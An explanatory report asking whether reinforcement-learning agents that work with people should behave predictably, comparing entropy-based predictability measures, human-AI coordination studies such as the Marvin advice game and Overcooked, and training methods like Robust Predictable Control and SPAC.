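# Should reinforcement-learning agents that work with people behave predictably?

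## What makes an agent's behaviour predictable, low in entropy or simple?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of the environment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an *action* (the force at each joint) and receives a number, the *reward* (perhaps its forward speed). The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and often chance. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and the total reward over one episode, such as one attempt to cross a room, is the *return*. Training adjusts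 the policy to maximise the expected return.

That goal doesn't cover how the behaviour looks from outside. If a steady gait and a lurching one earn the same return, nothing in standard training favours the steady one. Training may even favour the lurching one. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* that many algorithms push agents to randomise their actions so that they explore more options.

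Some researchers have instead made simple or predictable behaviour part of the training goal. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) trained simulated robots to walk, run and stand with a penalty on irregular actions, and obtained repetitive gaits. They write that this preference for simple behaviour, which they call a simplicity bias, can harm performance in tasks that inherently demand complex and unpredictable behaviour, such as poker. But they add that consistent and predictable behaviour is highly desirable in some applications, such as agents that interact with humans.

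Their experiments did not test either part of this claim. All six tasks involved locomotion, with no opponent or human partner, and they leave human-machine interaction to future work. Jarne Ornia and colleagues are more guarded about the general case and do not hold that every agent needs to be predictable or that predictability is always desirable.

Whether the two claims are right depends a good deal on what "predictable" means. Researchers use at least five quantities to measure predictability or the closely related idea of simplicity.

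### Entropy, and four agents that press keys

Most of these quantities build on *entropy*, Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has 0. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, equivalently describe entropy as the average amount of memory, in bits, needed to store the outcomes. The *conditional entropy* H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Much of the difference between the measures below lies in what they use as Y.

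Four toy agents illustrate how predictability, low entropy and simplicity differ. Each faces a lamp that turns red or green at random at every step, and presses a left or right key 100 times. The presses do not affect the lamp.

- One agent alternates, always starting with left. For an observer who knows this habit the whole run holds 0 bits of uncertainty.
- One tosses a fair coin before every press. The run holds 100 bits, however long the observer has studied the agent.
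- One tosses a coin before the first press and then presses the same key 100 times. The run holds 1 bit, and the first press uses it up.
- One presses left on red and right on green. For an observer who sees the lamp the run holds 0 bits. For an observer who does not, it holds 100, and this agent looks exactly like the one with the coin.

### What the measures count

*Policy entropy* is the uncertainty about the next action for someone who knows the current state:

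$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s).$$

"Maximum entropy" methods, a mainstream family of algorithms, add policy entropy to the reward as a bonus. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, describe these methods as encouraging the agent to act as randomly as it can while still earning a high return. The same formula applies to language models, where each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) defines a model's policy entropy as the token-by-token entropy averaged over its responses. For continuous actions, such as the force at a joint, an integral replaces the sum and the result can fall below zero, so a single value means little without another to compare it with.

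Policy entropy is measured one step at a time, which can be misleading. For the agent that tosses a coin once and repeats the result, if the state includes only the step number and the colour of the lamp, each press looks fifty-fifty. The policy entropies then add up to 100 bits, although the whole run has only 1 bit of entropy. The sum is correct only if the state also includes the previous press.

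The *entropy rate* deals with this by looking at the whole sequence and asking how much uncertainty each further step adds on average:

$$h = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, H(X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T).$$

The sequence of key presses has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step for the agent that tosses a coin every time. The rate is 0 for the agent that tosses once, because a single bit averaged over an ever longer run approaches zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues apply the formula to the states an agent passes through rather than to its actions. They call an agent predictable if its next state is easy to predict from its past states, so their measure includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the policy. A robot with a deterministic policy has zero policy entropy, but on a slippery floor its path still has a positive entropy rate, which it can lower by walking where the floor is dry.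 The entropy rate of the states is arguably the better measure for a person trying to keep out of the robot's way, because that person needs to know where the robot will end up.

You and colleagues use *trajectory entropy*, the uncertainty about the whole sequence of actions for someone who knows the sequence of states:

$$H(a_{1:T-1} \mid z_{1:T}) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_{1:T-1} \mid z_{1:T})\big].$$

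Here z is a compact encoding of the state that the agent learns along with its policy. Their training goal is the expected return minus α times this entropy, where α is the *trade-off weight*: the larger it is, the more reward the agent gives up for regular behaviour. (Other papers write k or λ for the same role.)

Trajectory entropy is conditioned on the whole sequence of states, including those that come after each action, and these later states often reveal the action. Suppose the four agents walked left or right along a corridor instead of pressing keys, and suppose the state included their position and the encoding preserved it. Successive positions would then reveal every move, so the trajectory entropy would be 0 for all four, including the one that tosses a coin at every step. A low value therefore means that someone with a full record of the states could reconstruct the actions,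 but not necessarily that a bystander could have forecast them. The penalty did produce visibly cyclical movement in the robots, but that is a finding about those tasks and does not follow from the definition.

The term "trajectory entropy" also causes confusion, because Zhan and colleagues use it for the sum of the policy entropies along a trajectory, with later steps discounted. Without the discount, the coin-tossing walker in the corridor scores 100 bits under their definition and 0 under the other.

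A different tradition measures how complex a policy is by the *mutual information* between states and actions:

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

Policy complexity is the number of bits that an action reveals about the state, or equally the number that the state reveals about the action. It is lowest when the distribution over actions is the same in every state, and highest when each state has its own action. Still and Precup made an early argument for keeping it low in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*. They argued that if several policies earn the same return, a robot should use the one that takes the fewest bits to specify. They treated an action as a compressed summary of the state, so a policy that assigns the same action to many states gives a shorter summary. Lai and Gershman (2024) apply the same quantity to people, under the name policy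 complexity, in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. In three learning tasks with 200 online participants, they found that people came to favour actions that had often worked for them in other states, and so ignored some of the information about the current state.

The last measure needs no probabilities. It is the size of a record of the agent's behaviour after an ordinary file compressor has shrunk it. You et al. rounded states and actions to one decimal place and compressed them with bzip2. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető et al., 2023) used LZ4, which replaces a repeated stretch with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. Such programs shrink constant and periodic sequences a great deal and random ones hardly at all.

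*Compressed length* describes a single record, whereas entropy describes the source that produced it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the strings 0101010101 and 1001011100. A fair coin produces each with the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so Shannon's theory assigns both 10 bits of surprise. Yet 1001011100 is in one sense objectively more random, because it has no pattern that a short program could exploit. A string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute this length for every string, but a file compressor gives a rough upper estimate, which depends on the patterns that the compressor can exploit.

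Applied to the key-pressing agents, with the step number and the lamp as the state, the measures come out as follows.

| Agent | Uncertainty about the run, lamp hidden | Uncertainty about the run, lamp visible (trajectory entropy) | Mutual information between state and press | Compressed file of the presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit per press | short |
| Tosses a coin at every press | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits | long |
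| Tosses once and repeats | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | short |
| Copies the lamp | 100 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit per press | long |

The file is long for exactly the two agents whose runs contain 100 bits when the lamp is hidden, but no other two columns agree. By mutual information, the agent with the coin is as simple as an agent can be, with a score of 0, while the alternating agent is as complex as two keys allow, because the step number determines each press. This difference depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state included only the lamp and not the step number, the alternating agent would also score 0.

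### Deterministic, simple, and predictable to an observer

People tend to treat these properties as one, and the table already suggests that they come apart.

A policy is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state. In a finite environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action, at least one deterministic policy earns the highest possible return, as Still and Precup note. An agent alone with such a task therefore loses nothing in principle by giving up chance in its final policy. (Poker is another matter, because opponents can exploit a habit. Players there need mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities.)

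But a deterministic agent can be entirely unpredictable to an observer, as the lamp-copying agent is to anyone who cannot see the lamp. A harder case is the pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation that turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. If the generator is strong, Finzi and colleagues explain, no observer who lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of computing time can predict the next digit noticeably better than by guessing. If an agent read its key presses off such a string, its behaviour would involve no chance once the seed was set, but it would look like coin tosses to anyone without the seed.

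Simplicity and predictability are harder to separate, and some researchers deliberately equate them. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) write that "a policy's behavior is simple if it is predictable", and they limit the number of bits that the agent takes in from the whole sequence of states. This works well for an agent with a task to do, because it can save bits by staying in situations where it can predict what will happen next. But an agent can also take in no bits and still be unpredictable, so the definition fails in some cases. The coin-tossing agent takes in no bits from the lamp or the clock, because a coin is independent of everything and, by Crutchfield and Feldman's textbook definitions, the mutual information between independent variables is zero.

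According to *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020), an agent trained with a penalty on mutual information high enough to outweigh the reward may end up either doing the same thing everywhere or acting at random everywhere. The penalty is the same in both cases, but an observer could easily predict the agent's actions in the first case and could not predict them in the second.

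There is some evidence that this also happens outside the extreme case. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) trained agents on two small grid-navigation tasks, using penalties of varying strength and 50 training runs for each setting. They report that low-complexity policies varied more from run to run, and attribute this to more diffuse choices of action. The evidence is mixed, though, because they also describe larger variance at high complexity on one of the tasks, Cliff Walking.

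Predictable behaviour need not be simple either. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times, writes down the results, and has an agent replay that list every day. The list cannot be compressed, yet from the second day on, an observer who recorded the first day can predict every action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues have this sort of observer in mind when they say that an agent with minimum entropy repeats the same trajectory, so that inference from past data predicts it without error. A visitor who meets the agent for the first time has no past data from which to make such predictions.

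Predictability therefore depends on the observer. Crutchfield and Feldman list reasons why a process can look more random than it is, and most of them also apply to a person watching a robot. The person may not know the rules that govern it, may see too little of its inputs, may have watched for too short a time, or may be unable to do the calculation fast enough. Even with the alternating agent, an observer who knows that it alternates but not which key comes first initially lacks 1 bit of information. Saanum and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated sequence model could learn to predict complex sequences of actions, but a person may still find the same behaviour hard to predict.

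So a low score on any of these measures is at best indirect evidence that people will find an agent predictable, and researchers still need to test this with people. Nor does a low score establish that the behaviour is *legible*, meaning that an observer can quickly tell what goal the agent is pursuing.

### Other uses of "consistent" and "simplicity bias"

You and colleagues call behaviour consistent when one trained agent repeats itself over time. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it consistent when separate training runs of the same algorithm produce agents that behave alike. Randomness can help with this, because runs that all stay close to the policy that picks every action with equal probability also stay close to one another. Their method makes the policy more random where the agent's estimates of future reward are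 unsettled and less random as they settle. On 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs by up to a factor of about 100 without loss of performance. This might well matter to a person who has to get used to each new version of a robot, but two agents can have closely matching action probabilities while each remains hard to predict from one step to the next.

"Simplicity bias" has a second meaning, which is more common in machine learning at large. It is the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple functions of their inputs without explicit encouragement, even when they are large enough to fit intricate ones. The two meanings are easy to confuse because Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, study this tendency within reinforcement learning. They designed a network architecture to strengthen the bias, and measured it by breaking down the output of freshly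 initialised networks into waves of different frequencies. The more the low frequencies dominate, the smoother the function and the higher the score.

That score depends only on the shape of the map from inputs to outputs, not on any sequence of actions or any observer. A network that outputs "left with probability one half" for every input computes a constant, the smoothest possible function, yet it controls the agent that tosses a coin at every press.

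## Why would predictable behaviour help people who work with an agent, and does it?

The reasoning in favour of predictable agents goes roughly like this:

1. People learn the habits of a consistent agent more easily than those of an erratic one.
2. Someone who knows an agent's habits can anticipate its actions and plan around them.
3. The person and the agent then do better at their joint task.
4. Over time, the person's trust comes to match what the agent can actually do.

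All four claims are plausible, but each has exceptions. Experiments support the reasoning fairly well in a narrow case, where an AI system makes recommendations and its errors follow a simple rule. There is much less evidence about reinforcement-learning agents trained with a penalty that makes their actions more regular.

### A matching game

Suppose a person and an agent repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B, at the same moment and without communicating. They score a point whenever they choose the same one. The agent picks A with probability p in every round, whatever happened before. If the person picks A with probability q, the chance of a match is

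$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q.$$

When p is above one half, the chance of matching grows with q, so the person should always pick A and will match with probability p. When p is below one half, the person should always pick B and will match with probability 1 − p. The best possible success rate is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p.

The table also gives a rough idea of how hard the agent's behaviour is to learn. The last column shows the chance that a newcomer who watches three rounds and then picks the action that was more common in them will pick the wrong one.

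| Agent's probability of A | Entropy of its choice | Partner's best success rate | Chance that three rounds mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 50% | neither action is wrong |
| 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 60% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 70% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 80% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 90% | 3% |
| 1 | 0 bits | 100% | 0% |

The first three claims therefore hold in this game, but the partner's success rate doesn't rise in proportion to the fall in entropy. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers entropy by only 0.12 bits and adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers entropy by 0.47 bits and adds 10 points. A penalty proportional to entropy gives the agent little reason to make the first change, although that change helps the partner more. People may also fall short of the best success rate. Someone who imitates the agent's frequencies, and picks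 A nine times in ten when p is 0.9, matches the agent's choice only 82% of the time.

In the table, p is the probability from the partner's point of view. For the lamp-copying agent, p is 0 or 1 in each round if the partner sees the lamp, and 0.5 if not.

Matching on A and matching on B are also worth the same in this game. Suppose instead that matching on B earns ten points and matching on A earns one. If the agent always picks A, its partner can predict it perfectly and still earns only one point per round. If the agent tosses a coin, a partner who always picks B earns five points per round on average. The partner can earn more with any agent that picks A less than nine times in ten than with the one that always picks A.

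*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from Overcooked, a video game that researchers have simplified to study cooperation. Two cooks in a small kitchen carry onions to pots, deliver the soup and share the score. The paper tests a program that searched for simulated partners with whom an agent would score badly. One of the partners it found stood still in a corner. Such a partner is very easy to predict, which has some value because the other cook can see at once that there is no point in waiting for help. But a partner who moved about a little erratically and delivered some soup would be more useful.

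### What people need to predict

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, base their case for predictability on how human teams operate. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) write in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that participants in joint activity must agree to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. They argue that when tasks depend heavily on each other, people can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to do this through long experience together, and bureaucracies with high staff turnover use fixed procedures to make up for the lack of that experience.

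A low-entropy policy is closer to the bureaucratic solution of following a set procedure. It could help people who have never worked with the agent, if they can figure out the procedure.

Klein and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis and no experiments, so they give reasons to expect a benefit but no estimate of its size. They also ask for more than regular behaviour. An agent should act "neither capriciously nor unobservably" and make its goals, condition and upcoming actions obvious to the people around it. One of their examples is a driver who rushes someone to hospital with the emergency blinkers on. The blinkers warn other drivers that the car will behave less regularly than usual, so they can allow for it.

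Their aviation examples make a similar point. Highly automated flight management systems often leave airline pilots wondering what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, though presumably not because it acts randomly. In another case, ice on a wing makes the lift uneven and the automation compensates without alerting the crew. The aircraft behaves as they expect, so they may notice nothing until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late or unprepared. An agent that smooths out every disturbance could likewise have a low entropy rate and still leave its partner unaware that it is nearing its limit.

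Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), who study joint action between people, distinguish predictions about what another person will do, when they will do it and where. The "what" includes the intention behind the action. Timing matters for tasks that require close coordination, and location matters when people share a space. A robot with a repetitive gait should be easier to predict in time and space, but people may not be able to tell from the gait where the robot is going or what it will do when it gets there.

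Klein and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable, and that the more a system adapts to its operators' working style, the more reluctant the operators may be to adapt their own.

In the matching game, whether a predictable agent helps depends on how the person plays. Suppose the agent repeats whatever the person chose in the previous round. It adapts to the person, and anyone who knows its rule can predict it completely. A person who keeps choosing B will match the agent in every round except perhaps the first, and can steer the pair towards the better-paid action. But if the person also copies the agent's previous choice, and the two start on different actions, they swap actions every round and never match.

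### Errors that people can learn

Probably the most direct test of the first three claims involves a system that gives advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a game in which online workers decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI system named Marvin recommends an answer for each object. A worker who accepts the recommendation earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, so accepting every recommendation breaks even if Marvin is right 80% of the time. Instead of relying on Marvin, the worker can press a "compute" button, which neither earns nor loses money. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, and workers could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin errs.

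Marvin's errors followed a formula. For instance, Marvin might be wrong about small circles and right about everything else. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and varied the formula, the number of features workers could see, and how strictly the errors followed the formula.

For example, one worker began to override Marvin on small red circles after a costly mistake, then lost money on small blue ones. Most of the worker's mistakes came before about round 45. By then, the worker had learned that small circles of any colour were a problem.

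Workers scored higher when the formula had a single clause, such as "red and square", than when it had two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Bansal and colleagues conclude that teams can perform differently with equally accurate systems, depending on how easily people can learn when those systems make errors.

One of their results shows that the length of a rule is not a reliable guide to how well people can work with it. For a given number of features, scores went up when the clause contained more conditions. This happened even though a formula such as "red, square and large" is longer than "red and square" and, by the researchers' definition, more complex. They explain the higher scores by the errors becoming more specific.

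The randomness conditions come closest to the matching game. In three of them, Marvin erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the formula and on none of the others. In all three, the share of workers who made the best choice rose during the game and reached 100%. In the fourth, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the formula and on 15% of the others. The share of workers who made the best choice barely rose in that condition and stayed close to 50%.

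The payoffs account for some of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that random errors stop people from learning. When Marvin is always right outside the formula, accepting its advice there earns 4 cents per object. When it is wrong there 15% of the time, accepting earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so a cautious worker who knew the formula but pressed "compute" every time would give up very little. Random errors therefore both obscure the rule and make it less valuable to someone who knows it.

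Bansal and colleagues also observed more rounds in the 70% condition in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. They take this as a sign that randomness makes it hard to trust Marvin and to learn when it errs. But for objects that fit the formula, accepting would have lost 10 cents on average, so declining was a good choice even when Marvin happened to be right.

The researchers set Marvin's errors themselves, so the differences in score are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. But the groups were small, and the researchers removed the bottom quarter of workers by performance to exclude spam, which may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn the rule. Follow-up work seems scarce. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

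The experiment supports making an agent's failures regular more than it supports making its actions regular. The workers never had to predict what Marvin would recommend, only whether it would be right. A good chess program, for example, can surprise its user at every move and still be reliably right. This limits how far the results carry over to reinforcement-learning agents, because an entropy penalty makes an agent's actions more regular but does not by itself make its mistakes easier to foresee.

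Developers can also make a system more predictable without changing it, by telling people how it fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments that tested descriptions of how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases, including its likely failures. The descriptions could improve joint performance, though the benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct an output they knew was wrong.

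What people have learned can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues examined this in a companion study of software updates, whose short version is *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They call an update backward compatible to the extent that the new system still gets right what the old one got right. They found that replacing a system with a more accurate but incompatible one can lower the team's performance.

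Marvin's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose Marvin errs on 20% of objects, all of them red squares, and the worker has learned to press "compute" for those. The worker then earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. After an update, Marvin errs on only 10% of objects, but all of them are small circles, on which the worker has learned to trust Marvin. The worker still presses "compute" for red squares and accepts Marvin's answer on the rest, and now earns 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.2 cents per object. Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the worker's earnings have fallen by more than half. They will rise to 3.6 cents once the worker learns to press "compute" only for small circles.

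Bansal and colleagues suggest training a system with a penalty for new errors in cases where users have learned to trust it. They also argue that a developer should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for users to learn. This is similar to using a trade-off weight in reinforcement learning, except that the developer gives up accuracy for a measured gain in team performance rather than for regularity itself.

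### Consistency ratings in Overcooked

The agents in Overcooked learn by reinforcement and act alongside people in real time, so they are closer to the agents this report is about. Many of them also have fixed habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) gives the example of an agent that settled on walking clockwise around a kitchen called Counter Circuit, which works well if the other cook also walks clockwise.

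Agents that practise only with copies of themselves are especially prone to such conventions. Chaudhary and colleagues describe these agents' policies as rigid and poor at generalising to new human partners. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, likewise write that the conventions often break down with unfamiliar partners. Different agents also learn different conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that, in a population of separately trained agents, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise from the same corner of a kitchen called Coordination Ring. A person who is used to one kind and meets the other will walk into it. Both kinds may be consistent, but the person still has to find out which one they are working with.

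Zhang and colleagues also asked people about consistency. They recruited 73 participants online and assigned each at random to one of the two kitchens. Every participant played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. After each game, participants rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven items, including "The agent was consistent in its actions".

One of the six agents came from the researchers' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which trains an agent with many different partners in many different kitchens. Participants scored significantly higher with this agent than with any of the other five. They also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Zhang and colleagues single out those three differences in the ratings and make no claim about consistency. They also don't analyse whether people who found an agent consistent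 scored higher with it or enjoyed the game more.

Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret. The six agents were trained differently, so they differ in skill, flexibility and many other ways as well as in regularity. A participant who has just done well might call the agent consistent because the game went smoothly. "Consistent" is also ambiguous, since an agent can be consistently helpful without repeating the same movements.

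Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the most successful agent was in one respect less predictable. They paired it with simulated partners at three stages of training and calculated the mutual information between its action and the partner's stage, given the state of the kitchen. In all five standard kitchens, the agent's choices showed a statistically significant dependence on the partner. In one situation, it tends to put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner is well trained, because the partner will probably add another. With a less trained partner, it prefers a different pot that needs only one more onion. An observer who sees the kitchen but doesn't know how skilled the partner is will find this agent harder to predict than one that always uses the nearest pot.

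People may still find such an agent dependable. Wang and colleagues trained an agent to adjust to its partner based on recent games, and report that human partners saw it as both more adaptive and more reliable. This goes somewhat against Klein and colleagues' worry about adaptable systems, although the agents again differed in more than one way.

The length of the games could also affect the results. If people need time to learn an agent's habits, a short game with a new agent favours agents that adapt to the person over those that require the person to adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an experiment with games of 2,400 time steps, or four minutes, twelve times as many steps as in Zhang and colleagues' games. The researchers chose this length partly to compare how well agents adapt within a game, and asked participants about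 trust, fluency and coordination. Games this long would also be a fairer test of a rigid but regular agent.

Many studies do not measure consistency. Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 participants play with six agents and rate them on adaptation, human-likeness and frustration. Their agent scored 38% higher than the previous best in the harder of two kitchens and about the same in the easier one. This result concerns training with challenging partners and does not show what effect consistent behaviour has.

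The joint score is also an imperfect measure of how well two players work together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and uses it. They found that leading agents rarely did this with their partners, and that higher-scoring teams did not necessarily do it more. People may compensate for an idle or unresponsive agent by doing more of the work themselves. A predictable agent might make that easier, and the score would then rise because the person had learned to work without the agent's help.

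The evidence is a little stronger for the benefits of an agent predicting a person. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and did so more accurately for people who scored higher. But skilled players probably move efficiently, which would make them both easier to predict and more successful, so the correlation doesn't show that being predictable raised their scores. When the researchers removed the component that trains the agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, scores fell clearly in games between separately trained agents. This suggests that learning to predict helps coordination, though the researchers say the mechanism is not fully understood, since the agent seems to pick up a partner's general skill level more than the partner's specific intentions.

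A cleaner test of the original argument would use a single training method and vary only the trade-off weight. People would play with the agents for long enough to learn their habits, and the researchers would record the players' predictions as well as their scores. If the more regular agents were also less skilled, the researchers would need to compare agents of equal skill, because lower skill could hide the benefit of regularity.

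### Whether trust follows

More trust is not necessarily better. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject its capabilities. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. If an agent is reliably bad, predictable behaviour helps its partner learn this and trust it less.

Lee and See also argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding impractical. This limits the fourth claim. Someone who could foresee everything an agent does would hardly need to trust it, so trust matters most where prediction fails. An agent's regular behaviour in familiar situations is only weak evidence of how it will cope with unexpected ones, and people may trust it too much.

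In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, when Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the formula, workers learned to accept its advice on other objects and to decline it where it was likely to be wrong. However, they got feedback immediately after every choice, and the errors kept following the same formula. Outside such a game, relying on a system can make people's decisions worse as well as better. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that AI predictions strongly swayed nurses' assessments of patients in both directions.

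In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, describing an AI system's failures to people could improve the human-AI team's results, but it had no significant effect on how trustworthy or helpful people judged the system to be. People can apparently get better at deciding when to rely on a system without changing their overall opinion of it. A single trust rating at the end of a game would not detect that improvement. A better measure would be how often people accept the agent's help when it is right and decline it when it is wrong.

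## How are agents trained to behave predictably?

Nobody trained Marvin or the Overcooked agents to be regular for its own sake. Researchers who do want regular agents mostly change the reward and leave the learning algorithm as it is. At each step they subtract a complexity cost c, multiplied by the trade-off weight:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\, c_t\big)\Big].$$

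The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Saanum and colleagues state the problem in this form and show that it also covers some older algorithms. If c is log π(a | s), the formula is the one used by soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum entropy algorithm. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it gives the agent a bonus for actions it was unlikely to take. The same formula can therefore train agents to be more random or less random, depending only on c.

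The four methods below all have versions built on SAC. SAC trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected return after each action, and an *actor*, the policy, which shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. Once the complexity penalty is part of the reward, the critic's estimates include future penalties too, so the agent can learn to take a heavily penalised action now if it leads to states where regular behaviour is easy.

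### A budget of bits

Robust Predictable Control (RPC), the 2021 method of Eysenbach and colleagues, limits how much the agent takes in. An encoder φ(z | s) turns each state into a code z, and the policy chooses its action from the code alone. Training maximises the expected return subject to

$$I(s_{1:\infty};\, z_{1:\infty}) \le B,$$

so the sequence of codes may carry at most B bits about the sequence of states.

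This mutual information is hard to compute, because it depends on how often each code occurs across everything the agent might experience. But any guess m at the distribution of codes gives an upper bound:

$$I(s;z) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\varphi(z\mid s)}{m(z)}\right].$$

The better the guess, the tighter the bound. Earlier methods of this kind used one fixed guess for every state. RPC replaces it with a model that forecasts the next code from the current code and action, and the agent collects the modified reward

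$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t) - \log \varphi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

Eysenbach and colleagues count only the bits that the agent did not predict. Suppose the code has eight possible values and the encoder picks one of them with certainty. Without a forecast, specifying that value takes 3 bits. If the model had given the value a probability of one half, the forecast would account for 2 of those bits, and 1 would count against the agent. If the model had given it a probability of 0.9, only about 0.15 bits would count.

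The encoder, the model and the policy all train on this one objective. The critic can take the full state as input, since the agent needs the critic only during training. The penalty per bit, λ, rises when the agent exceeds its bit budget and falls when the agent stays below it.

An agent can reduce its penalty by using a cruder code, or by seeking situations where the next code is easy to forecast, for instance by staying further behind other cars. It can also reduce the penalty by choosing codes at random, which is less desirable. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best encoder starts from the model's forecast and gives more probability to codes that lead to higher returns. Where no code is better than another, the encoder draws a code from the forecast, however spread out it is. They also show that maximum entropy reinforcement learning is a special case of their method, in which the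 code is the action and the forecast treats all actions as equally likely.

The forecast is also private. It concerns the agent's internal code and starts from the previous code, and a bystander has access to neither. What the budget does limit is how much the agent depends on fresh observations. Suppose the agent ran blindfolded and fed its policy the forecast codes instead of observed ones. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that its expected return would fall by at most

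$$R_{\max}\sqrt{B/2},$$

where R_max is the highest return that any trajectory can earn. For a budget of 0.02 this is a tenth of R_max. For a budget of 2 or more it is all of it, so the guarantee becomes empty. Some of their agents used 0.3 bits per observation and would reach that point after about seven observations.

### Scoring the sequence of actions

Saanum and colleagues (2023) leave the agent's inputs alone and look at what it does. Their Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC) adds a sequence model, a small transformer that predicts the next action from at least the last five. The cost is

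$$c_t = \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log p_{\text{seq}}(a_t\mid a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The agent receives more reward when the sequence model assigned its action a high probability. This encourages it to visit states where it can repeat its actions, and to act in ways that signal what it will do next. SPAC agents often held some joints at a constant force and switched others between two extremes.

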